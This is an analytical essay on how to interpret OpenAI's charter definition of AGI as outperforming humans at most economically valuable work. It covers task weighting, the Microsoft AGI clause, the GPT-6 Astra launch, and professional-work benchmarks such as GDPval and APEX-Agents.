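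At least one serious promise in OpenAI's charter depends on this definition. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. To keep the promise, OpenAI would need to know roughly how far away AGI is, but the charter contains no test, no list of jobs and no rule for adding them up. OpenAI also expects AI to have a broad impact on society before AGI, so even a billion users wouldn't show that a system was AGI.

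### What counts as outperforming humans

A system can be "highly autonomous" even if people check its work, because people check human work too. A partner may have to approve every contract a trainee solicitor drafts, but the trainee still wrote them. A more useful test is how often the partner has to change something. If the partner corrects two of the 100 contracts a system drafts, the system is doing the work, but if the partner corrects 40, it is closer to an assistant.

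Approval rules can also make a system look less autonomous than it is. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a post for business customers, describes "confirmation policies", which can require a person to approve an action with serious consequences. A customer may require approval for a payment that the model is able to send, because the customer doesn't want to risk it. This kind of deployment friction is little evidence of what the model can do.

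"Outperform" is stricter than "match". Suppose judges compare a system's work with a professional's 100 times, and the system wins 40, ties 25 and loses 35. Its win-or-tie rate is 65%, but it wins only 40% of the comparisons, or 53% excluding ties. A win-or-tie rate above half therefore doesn't quite show that a system outperforms professionals, as the charter's definition requires.

It is also unclear whether doing the same work faster counts as outperforming humans. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research who has been using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that it does nothing he couldn't do on his own but does it faster. He meant this partly as a criticism, but under the charter it could count in Astra's favour, since an employer has good reason to prefer a machine that produces the same translation in a minute instead of a day.

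The definition also doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform. Most people can't fly a plane, so even an autopilot too poor for any airline to use would outperform them. It makes more sense to compare a system with people who do the job for a living, but they increasingly use AI themselves. A system can outperform an accountant who works as accountants did in 2018 much sooner than one who has an AI assistant, because it can't outperform the second until the accountant adds nothing to the AI's work.

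OpenAI's definition refers to "systems", in the plural, so a thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one task, could together satisfy it even though none of them would be general. This reading fits the wording, but it conflicts with the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence", and OpenAI presumably didn't intend it.

### "Most" depends on the weights

To turn "most" into a number, one has to list the tasks that people do for pay and give each a weight:

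share = (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here *bᵢ* is 1 if the system outperforms humans at task *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that task. The system passes if the share is more than one half. The weights could be the number of people who do the work, the hours they spend on it or the wages they earn, and the choice can determine whether the system passes.

Suppose desk work makes up 40% of jobs but 60% of wages, because the average desk job pays 2.25 times as much as the average job elsewhere. A system that is better than people at all desk work and nothing else would pass with 60% if work is weighted by wages, but fail with 40% if it is weighted by jobs. The right weighting depends on the purpose. A trade union that wants to know how many of its members a machine could replace should count jobs, and an investor who wants to know how much of the wage bill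 it could replace should count wages.

"Economically valuable" suggests weighting jobs by wages rather than by number of workers, but wages measure value only roughly. If nurses win a 20% pay rise after a strike, nursing gets a bigger weight, although neither the nurses' work nor the machine has changed. Wages also leave out unpaid work, such as a parent looking after a child at home, even though a childminder is paid to do the same thing.

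When the share is close to half, small details can also decide whether a system counts as AGI. If the system is better than humans at only 80% of desk work, its share by wages falls from 60% to 48%, and it fails. But other jobs include some desk work, such as a nurse's notes and a builder's invoices. If that paperwork is a tenth of the value of those jobs and the system is better at all of it, its share rises by 4 points to 52%, and it passes.

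Counting whole jobs instead of tasks makes an even bigger difference. If every job consists of ten equally valuable tasks and a system is better than people at nine of them, it scores 90% by tasks but 0% by jobs, because it does no job better from start to finish. Counting jobs seems too harsh here, since an employer could give the leftover tasks from ten jobs to one person and let the machine do the rest. On the other hand, the nine tasks may be worth doing only if the tenth gets done, as when a system can prepare a house sale but can't be trusted to transfer the money.

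### Physical work

The definition in OpenAI's charter includes physical work, which other definitions often exclude. The Singapore Consensus covers only cognitive work, and Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider only non-physical tasks. Laying bricks is economically valuable, so it counts under the charter, and a system without a robot can't do it.

If physical work has a share *p* of the total weight, a system that cannot do physical work has to outperform humans at more than 0.5/(1 − *p*) of the remaining work.

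| Share of work that is physical | Share of the remaining work the system must do better |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 56% |
| 20% | More than 63% |
| 30% | More than 71% |
| 40% | More than 83% |
| 50% or more | It can't pass |

In the imaginary economy, 60% of jobs are not desk work. If all of those jobs are physical, no software could pass a test that counts jobs, however intelligent it was. The same software could pass a test that counts wages by outperforming humans at five-sixths of desk work. Failing the test that counts jobs would then be evidence about the state of robotics, and very little evidence about how well the system thinks.

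Real jobs are harder to sort because many mix mental and physical work. A plumber also diagnoses problems and sets prices, and a surgeon also reads scans. An AI could take over those mental tasks. It could also direct a person who does the physical work, as the agent that runs the Stockholm café directs its baristas, but it would be hard to argue that directing baristas amounts to outperforming humans at making coffee.

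### Automated work gets cheaper

A system's share of economically valuable work can also fall because the system succeeds. Suppose people spend $60 of every $100 on desk work and $40 on other work, and then an AI becomes available that does desk work better than people for a tenth of the price. If people buy the same amount of work as before, they now spend $6 on desk work and $40 on everything else. Desk work has fallen from 60% of spending to about 13%, so a system that used to pass the test now fails it, although it is as good as it was.

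In practice people would buy more. How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, which also governs sales in the vending machine simulation. With a constant elasticity of size *e*, spending on desk work becomes $60 × 0.1^(1−*e*). In the table, spending on other work stays at $40.

| Elasticity | Spending on desk work after the price cut | Desk work's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6 | 13% |
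| 0.5 | $19 | 32% |
| 1 | $60 | 60% |
| 1.5 | $190 | 83% |

So the share shrinks if the elasticity is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Few people would want ten times as many tax returns at any price, but they might well want ten times as much software. Similarly, when machines make goods cheaper, services that still need people, such as live music, tend to take up a larger share of total spending, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

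One could avoid the problem by fixing the weights at their level in some year, such as 2018, when OpenAI published the charter, but the year can't be too long ago. In 1800 most people worked on farms, and machines have long been better than people at ploughing and threshing. With weights from 1800, farm machines would fall short of the definition mainly because people have to operate them. Fixed weights also leave out work invented since the chosen year. The least bad choice is probably to base the weights on the wages people earned just before the system arrived.

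### The AGI clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft

For almost seven years, a lot of money depended on what AGI meant. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the term through OpenAI's announcements. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

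As Willison points out, an agreement like that needs something more concrete than the charter's definition. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had used a profit test in an agreement the year before. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

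This rule makes sense as a condition for repayment. The early investors' profits were capped, and Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay those investors in full. The rule also protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which stood to gain from one. But it is a very strange definition of AGI. If the investors had accepted a cap half as high, the threshold would have been $50 billion, and the same system could have qualified as AGI years earlier.

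In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit either the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it or the mystique of a fringe ideology. They quote OpenAI's charter, but the profit threshold is a much better example because it was itself an economic arrangement.

In October 2025 the two companies changed who would decide. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI that it made. Several things depended on the verdict:

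- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI.
- The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI, so it had less to lose from a declaration of AGI. The panel was an improvement, because OpenAI would no longer judge its own claim to have reached AGI. But the announcement named no members and gave no standard for them to apply. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, without saying what it was.

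The clause ended on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* agrees. The agreement had provided for the panel for six months, and the panel apparently never received a declaration to verify.

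AGI still had no settled definition. According to The Decoder, the immediate reason for the new deal was that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which might have broken its contract with Microsoft. That April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as putting less weight on AGI than the charter does and more on how AI is already changing society.

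### A developer's profit and a system's ability

The $100 billion threshold and Suleyman's test both count profit, but they count different people's. Suleyman's test measures what a system does with money it receives. The contract was about what OpenAI could earn by selling access to its systems, which depends on much more than how well they work:

developer's profit = number of sales × (price − running cost) − research and other fixed costs

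A mediocre system can earn a great deal if enough people pay for it. If 100 million subscribers pay $20 a month and each costs $10 a month to serve, the developer makes $12 billion a year before fixed costs. At that rate, it would make $100 billion in eight years and four months, even if the system never improved.

A brilliant system can also make no profit. If three developers sold equally good systems that did all desk work better than people do, each would cut its price to win customers until the price was close to the running cost. The systems might transform the economy while all three companies struggled to cover the cost of their research. A developer may even report a loss in the year it has the best model in the world, because it is spending $40 billion on training the next one.

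Most of the value of good work goes to the customer. If an accountant would charge $1,000 for a set of accounts, and the developer sells an equally good set for $20 at a running cost of $5, the system has done $1,000 worth of work at the old price and the developer has made a profit of $15. At that rate, the developer would have to sell about 6.7 billion sets of accounts to make $100 billion.

The reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate the profits, so OpenAI might not have had to earn the money first. That would have avoided the long wait, but the test would then have depended on a forecast of prices, rivals and demand instead of profits an auditor could check. Two companies with opposite interests would have had to agree on that forecast.

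### September 2026: "Welcome to the AGI era"

By September 2026 OpenAI could call a model AGI without affecting its deal with Microsoft. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, held a briefing for reporters. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition and ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era."

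*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account from The New Stack in which a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Only days earlier, Altman had dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*. Gizmodo reports that earlier in the year he had called it "not a super useful term". The two men don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can think a term is useless and still think a new model fits it. In Siegler's view, Brockman was using AGI as exactly the marketing term it had become.

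### Did OpenAI say that Astra met the charter's definition?

Accounts of the launch disagree about whether OpenAI presented Astra as AGI. The news aggregator Kagi News (2026) summarised OpenAI as saying that Astra had crossed the threshold of AGI, then gave the charter's definition. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company sees Astra as the likely onset of AGI, and quoted the charter to explain the term. But Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI.

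Horne is right. OpenAI's launch post, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place shortly before the launch, the interviewer talked about definitions of AGI at some length, but Brockman didn't mention the charter. He said that everyone has their own definition and that the idea is "blurry". He also said that "we're into the AGI era now", but thought the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. His uncertainty suggests that he hadn't measured Astra against the charter.

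The Guardian's report, whose opening AInauten reproduces, also attributes the claim to Brockman. Journalists probably put the charter's wording next to his remark to explain what AGI meant, leading readers to take this as a claim to have met the charter's definition.

The journalists used different definitions. Franzen quoted the charter correctly. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gave OpenAI's definition as doing *all* economically valuable work at least as well as humans. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, used "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. A system that did 60% of economically valuable work better than humans would meet the charter's definition but fall far short of Forlini's.

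A formal reply came a week later from the AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on the subject. By then Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had also announced that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and adds that researchers have no generally accepted test to offer them. (It attributes "I do think we're there" to the Stratechery interview, but the transcript doesn't contain it.)

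The AGI Society then compares Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests, including Turing's and Nilsson's. Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. It scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that Astra can learn something new quickly, which matters in almost any job. But solving these puzzles isn't paid work, and the organisers warn that a near-perfect score doesn't prove AGI.

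### The case for and against Astra

The best argument that Astra meets the charter's definition starts with how it uses a computer. Brockman told Stratechery that for the past two years, someone had to write a special connector before an AI could use a piece of software, and much software had no way to attach one. A model that reads the screen and works the keyboard and mouse can in principle use any program a person can. Brockman called this "almost this universal connector". OpenAI's examples include laying out a circuit board, drafting a tax return and updating customer records. If this works reliably, a single system can attempt nearly all desk work, which might well be more than half of all work, measured by wages.

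Astra was also clearly better at such work than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, Astra scored 41.4% against Sol's 18.1%. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

But an AI that can attempt any task doesn't necessarily outperform people at most of them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AI became general when it acquired language. By that standard, AGI arrived years before Astra. Early chatbots could attempt almost any desk job, but did most of them worse than a professional would.

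The benchmark scores don't fill this gap because they measure the percentage of a test that Astra got right, not the percentage of the economy's work at which it beats people. If physical work were 30% of all wages and each score were wrongly treated as the share of other work that Astra does better than people, the OSWorld score would give 0.726 × 70%, or 51%, and Astra would just pass. The AutomationBench score would give 29%, and Astra would fail badly. The OSWorld score also includes partial credit, and an employer may have little use for a partly finished task.

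OpenAI's own table also shows that Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Astra did better on many individual tests, including AutomationBench. Still, if broad ability at a computer is enough to make Astra AGI, it would be hard to deny that Claude Fable 5.1 is AGI too.

The AGI Society also questions which system should get the credit. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it, so the AGI Society doesn't treat the discovery as evidence of what Astra can do. The charter's plural "systems" would let OpenAI count both models together, but the claim would then be about everything OpenAI had built rather than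 the product it was releasing.

Critics at the time mostly accepted that Astra was a large advance. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, called it "proto-AGI" and concluded that the public evidence did not yet show that it outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. Fried cautioned that it was not yet clear how well Astra could do such advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors.

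Astra probably did not meet the charter's definition at its launch. It would certainly fail if work were weighted by number of jobs and more than half of those jobs were physical. It might have come close if work were weighted by wages, speed counted in its favor, and the comparison were with people who don't use AI, but nobody published the figures needed to tell. Measuring this would require a list of paid tasks, a weight for each, and a fair comparison with people who do them for a living. OpenAI already has roughly this kind of test, GDPval, in which experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, but the tables in the launch post don't include it.

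## Matching professionals on single work tasks

In GDPval, OpenAI's own test of paid work, professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) quotes Tejal Patwardhan, an OpenAI researcher, calling it "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI". By April 2026 the best model won or tied about 85% of its comparisons. The score is impressive, but the test is named after gross domestic product (GDP) and covers much less of the economy than that name suggests.

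### How OpenAI chose the work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, explain how they got from the whole US economy to a list of tasks:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, finance and government.
2. In each sector they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They had GPT-4o label the tasks that O\*NET, a US government database of jobs, lists for each occupation. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, after weighting them by factors such as importance and frequency. Retail trade supplied only four occupations, which made 44 in all.
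3. They hired professionals from those occupations to write at least 30 tasks for each, or 1,320 in total.

The professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and fewer than one applicant in ten was accepted. They based each task on real work and supplied the request and a finished product (the "deliverable"). About five people then reviewed each task. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average, though a few take weeks.

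Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces a task for the audio technician of a touring band, who has to draw a one-page plan of the stage showing each musician's microphones, amplifiers and speakers, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The request runs to several paragraphs and even specifies that the drummer's speaker should stand diagonally in front of the drummer, at about 10 o'clock.

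### Blind comparisons and the win-or-tie rate

A grader from the same occupation receives the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables. Each comparison takes over an hour. For the launch, OpenAI ran each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

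The headline score is the win-or-tie rate:

win-or-tie rate = (wins + ties) / comparisons

A score of 50% means that graders judged the model's work to be at least as good as the professional's in half of the comparisons. This is slightly below parity, because a tie counts the same as a win. Two equally good accountants who tied in 20 of 100 comparisons would each score 60%. The score doesn't mean that the model can do half of the job, or that the other half of its work is useless.

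Two expert graders who judged the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, on a scale where a tie counts as half a win. Suppose one deliverable in each comparison is truly better and each grader independently picks it with probability *q*. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong, so *q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71, which gives *q* ≈ 0.82. A system that did slightly better work than the professional on every task would then win only about 82% of its comparisons. Graders agree more when the gap in quality is obvious, so a much better system could score higher. But once a system scores above about 80%, its remaining losses probably reflect disagreement among graders as well as its own failures.

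### The public tasks and the automatic grader

OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, so that anyone can run them. But this also lets developers tune their models to them. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could do better on GDPval, and it did.

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also released an automatic grader, a model that predicts which deliverable an expert would prefer. It agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agree with each other 71% of the time. If ties were rare, chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so the grader's agreement above chance is roughly three-quarters of the experts'. The grader can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, and it is less accurate on the work of OpenAI's strongest models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this lower accuracy with earlier evidence that models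 favour their own answers, and they don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

At the launch in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, at 47.6%. The win rate of OpenAI's models had risen from 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5, released a little over a year later. Human experts still did the judging when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that December, according to AI News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work*.

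OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It doesn't say whether people or the automatic grader did the judging, which makes the comparison with 2025 less certain. Still, GPT-5.5 would have lost as often as it won only if about 70% of its comparisons were ties, so it was almost certainly ahead of the professionals on these tasks.

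These appear to be the latest published rates from comparisons with human work. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported a different measure, GDPval-AA. In September, TechRepublic called GDPval's absence from the GPT-6 Astra launch "an odd omission".

GDPval-AA is a version of the test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It uses the same 220 public tasks, but both the method and the graders are different. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model works as an agent for up to 250 steps. One of three AI judges, made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compares its files with another model's. The results become Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which

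expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

A tie counts as half a win. The table shows selected ratings from late November 2026. The last column is the score the formula predicts against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the Chinese model whose rating Artificial Analysis fixes at 1600.

| Model | Rating | Margin of error | Expected score against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
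| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ± 26 | 82% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ± 25 | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ± 27 | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | ± 27 | 79% |
| Qwen4 Max | 1809 | ± 24 | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1733 | ± 24 | 68% |

The top three are effectively tied. Two of them come from Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot, which have no models on the judging panel, so judges favouring their own maker's models can't fully explain the ranking.

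The ratings don't show how the models compare with people, because the fixed point is now another model. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1000, and GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1531. That implies an expected score of about 96% against a professional, compared with the 84.9% that OpenAI had reported. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of 962 in OpenAI's July table implies only 45%, compared with 67.3%. GPT-5.5 is ahead of Gemini by both methods, but the gap is much larger with AI judges. One likely reason is that AI judges are more consistent than human experts, whose disagreements pull every score towards 50%. The models also had different tools in the two tests.

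Ratings from different versions can't be compared either. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rating of 1932 for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, but a week later the same model was rated 1818 on the new version. Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored the scale again in September.

### How checking the work shrinks the saving

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) claims that the best models did GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts, but notes that these figures count only the model's running time and price. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what happens to these savings when a professional has to check the result.

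In their model, the professional gives the task to the AI, reviews what it produces and, if it isn't good enough, does the task by hand. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's running time, *R* the time to review its work, *H* the time to do the task by hand and *w* the chance that the work is good enough. For *w* they use the model's win rate. On the public tasks *H* averages 404 minutes and *R* averages 109. GPT-5 is 90 times faster than a person, so *M* is about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate is 39%. The expected time is therefore

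4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

Using GPT-5 and reviewing its work is only 1.12 times faster than doing everything by hand. If reviewing took no time, the professional would save 153 minutes per task, but it takes 109 minutes, which reduces the saving to 44. Doing the task by hand costs $361 and reviewing costs $86. The expected cost with GPT-5 is about $307, a saving of 15%.

The professional could also keep asking for new versions until one is good enough. This takes (*M* + *R*)/*w* minutes on average, or about 291 for GPT-5.

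| Model | Win rate | Speed-up with no review | Try once, then do it by hand | Keep trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A speed-up below 1 means that using the model wastes time. Trying the model once saves time only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is about 28% with GPT-5's running time. GPT-4o's *w* was far below that, so a professional who used it would have lost about an hour per task.

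The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much time better models would save. With GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% and the other numbers unchanged, the expected time falls to about 175 minutes, a 2.3-fold speed-up. Even a model that never failed would take 113.5 minutes including the review, a speed-up of only 3.6-fold. To save much more, people would have to check the work faster or less often.

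Several of the model's assumptions are debatable. A deliverable that loses to an expert's may still be usable, so *w* is too low in that respect. A manager would often review a human's work too, which the model leaves out, and reviewers would get faster with practice. On the other hand, the "keep trying" column assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but an AI that fails a task once will probably fail it again. The model also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

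### Rare disasters and usable failures

To see how bad the failures were, OpenAI had other experts re-examine tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, and about 26% bad. They judged just under half acceptable but worse than the human's work. In the remaining 23%, they preferred GPT-5's version.

If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, about 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use and more than 80% were usable, assuming that everything that won or tied was usable. This is far better than its win-or-tie rate of 39% suggests. But about one deliverable in 55 was catastrophic. A firm that skipped all review would save about $360 per task, but would lose money overall if catastrophic errors cost it more than about $20,000 each on average. A wrong diagnosis can easily cost that much. Two models with the same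 win-or-tie rate can differ greatly in how often they make catastrophic errors.

### What GDPval leaves out

A GDPval task starts with a complete request and ends with a single submission. In the audio technician's task, for example, the request includes the detail that the drummer also sings, and the band's manager never sends the plan back with changes. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models also did worse on longer tasks.

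The test excludes physical work, conversations with other people, proprietary software tools, and work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. Registered nurses pass the 60% rule and have the second-highest total wages on the list, but GDPval can test only their desk work, such as writing a care plan, and not physical tasks such as changing a dressing. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) recommends that a benchmark make clear both which work it represents and which part of that work its score evaluates, and for nursing the two are very different.

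Formatting affects the scores a good deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on slides and 46% on PDFs but only 14% on plain text. GPT-5, the more accurate of the two models overall, had a win rate of 22% on plain text. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since different occupations submit plain text and slides. But OpenAI also raised GPT-5's win rate by five points by changing its instructions, mostly to make it check its layouts. Before that, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. An employer would care about this improvement in layout, but it doesn't make the analysis better.

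### APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam

Two newer tests set longer tasks and grade the work against a fixed standard instead of comparing it with a human's. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, January 2026) contains 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The agent works in one of 33 simulated workplaces, each with its own files and applications, and has to find what it needs. A task might be to value a company in a spreadsheet or review a contract. According to *Apodex 1.1* (2026), an AI developer's technical report, GDPval emphasises the quality of a finished product across many occupations, while APEX-Agents emphasises sustained work across files and applications.

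An agent passes an APEX-Agents task only if it satisfies every item on an expert's checklist. An agent with an independent 90% chance of satisfying each item on a ten-item checklist would pass only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its tasks. The best score at launch was 24.0%, by Gemini 3 Flash, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Those models are now about a year old, so the score is weak evidence about current ones. It also isn't evidence that people were better at the other 76% of the tasks, because a human analyst can miss a checklist item too.

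APEX-Agents tasks are set in realistic workplaces, but most ask for a written answer instead of a document or spreadsheet, according to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools that agents use. The study used its own software and each model's default level of reasoning, and cautions that its scores aren't directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard, which uses the maximum level.

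*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers more of the economy but again excludes physical industries. More than 250 industry experts helped develop over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, which were chosen with the help of the US government's classification of occupations. Testers can verify the outcomes of the tasks, so the score doesn't depend on which of two documents a grader prefers.

OpenAI's July 2026 launch post for GPT-5.6 Sol gives the model's score on Agents' Last Exam as 52.7% in a table and 53.6% in the text, compared with 40.5% for Claude Fable 5. In the same table, Fable 5 scored slightly higher on GDPval-AA, with 1,760 to Sol's 1,748. This suggests that producing documents judges like and finishing long jobs correctly are somewhat different skills.

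When the paper came out in June, agents fully passed fewer than 1% of the tasks in the exam's hardest tier on average. This doesn't conflict with the overall scores, because the average includes weaker agents and the overall scores probably include a lot of easier work. But an employer who heard only "53%" might expect the system to succeed about half the time on the firm's most difficult projects, which would be far too optimistic.

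### How much of "most economically valuable work"?

The best argument for treating GDPval as evidence of AGI under OpenAI's charter is its high human baseline. AGI under the charter must outperform humans, and GDPval compares models with experienced professionals whom OpenAI selected for their careers. A model that usually beats them at writing a legal brief or an audit report would beat the average lawyer or accountant even more often. The leading models probably do outperform most people who do self-contained desk tasks for a living, when the tasks come with good instructions.

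GDPval's 44 occupations fall well short of *most* work. People in them earn about $3 trillion a year, while all US wages came to roughly $10.5 trillion in 2024. A system that was better than people at everything in all 44 would therefore cover less than 30% of work weighted by wages. Much of the rest is also desk work, and a system that did well on GDPval would probably be good at a lot of it, but GDPval doesn't test that.

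The scores also weight each occupation equally. In the public set, concierges have five tasks, the same number as general and operations managers, although the managers as a group earn about 265 times as much. Seven of the occupations earn more than half of the $3 trillion. A system that beat professionals at every task in the other 37 and none in these seven would score 84%, but it would not be better at most of the work by value, even within GDPval's list. Publishing a wage-weighted score would be an easy improvement.

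Other tests have a similar problem. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared agent benchmarks with data on human jobs and found that the benchmarks concentrate outside the kinds of work that account for most labour and economic value. APEX-Agents, for instance, covers three well-paid professions and leaves out nursing, sales and general management.

Finally, the charter requires the systems to be "highly autonomous", but in GDPval a person has already done some of the job. Somebody noticed that the band needed a stage plan, asked the musicians what they play and wrote it all down. A win-or-tie rate of 85% is strong evidence that a model can do the rest, but much weaker evidence that a company could dismiss the technician, who may spend more of the week finding out what the band needs than drawing the plan. Tests of whole projects, such as the freelance jobs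 in the Remote Labor Index, come closer to measuring whether a model could replace a worker.

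## Completing whole paid projects

GPT-5.5 did at least as well as professionals in about 85% of its GDPval comparisons. When researchers gave the same model whole freelance projects, human judges found its work as good as the original freelancer's in only 6%. A model can go wrong in many more ways when making an animated advertisement or a set of architectural drawings than when writing a report. But the two tests also differ in several other ways, and the length of the work seems to matter less than one might expect.

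### SWE-Lancer: $1 million of freelance coding

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, which eWeek dates to 18 February 2025, was an early attempt to score models by the prices paid to freelancers. It contains more than 1,400 real jobs, worth $1 million in total, from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Maginative's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Tests AI Models Against Real-World Software Engineering Tasks* explains that the jobs include both coding and managerial decisions, such as choosing between rival proposals for a fix. A model that gets a job right is credited with the job's price, but no money is paid.

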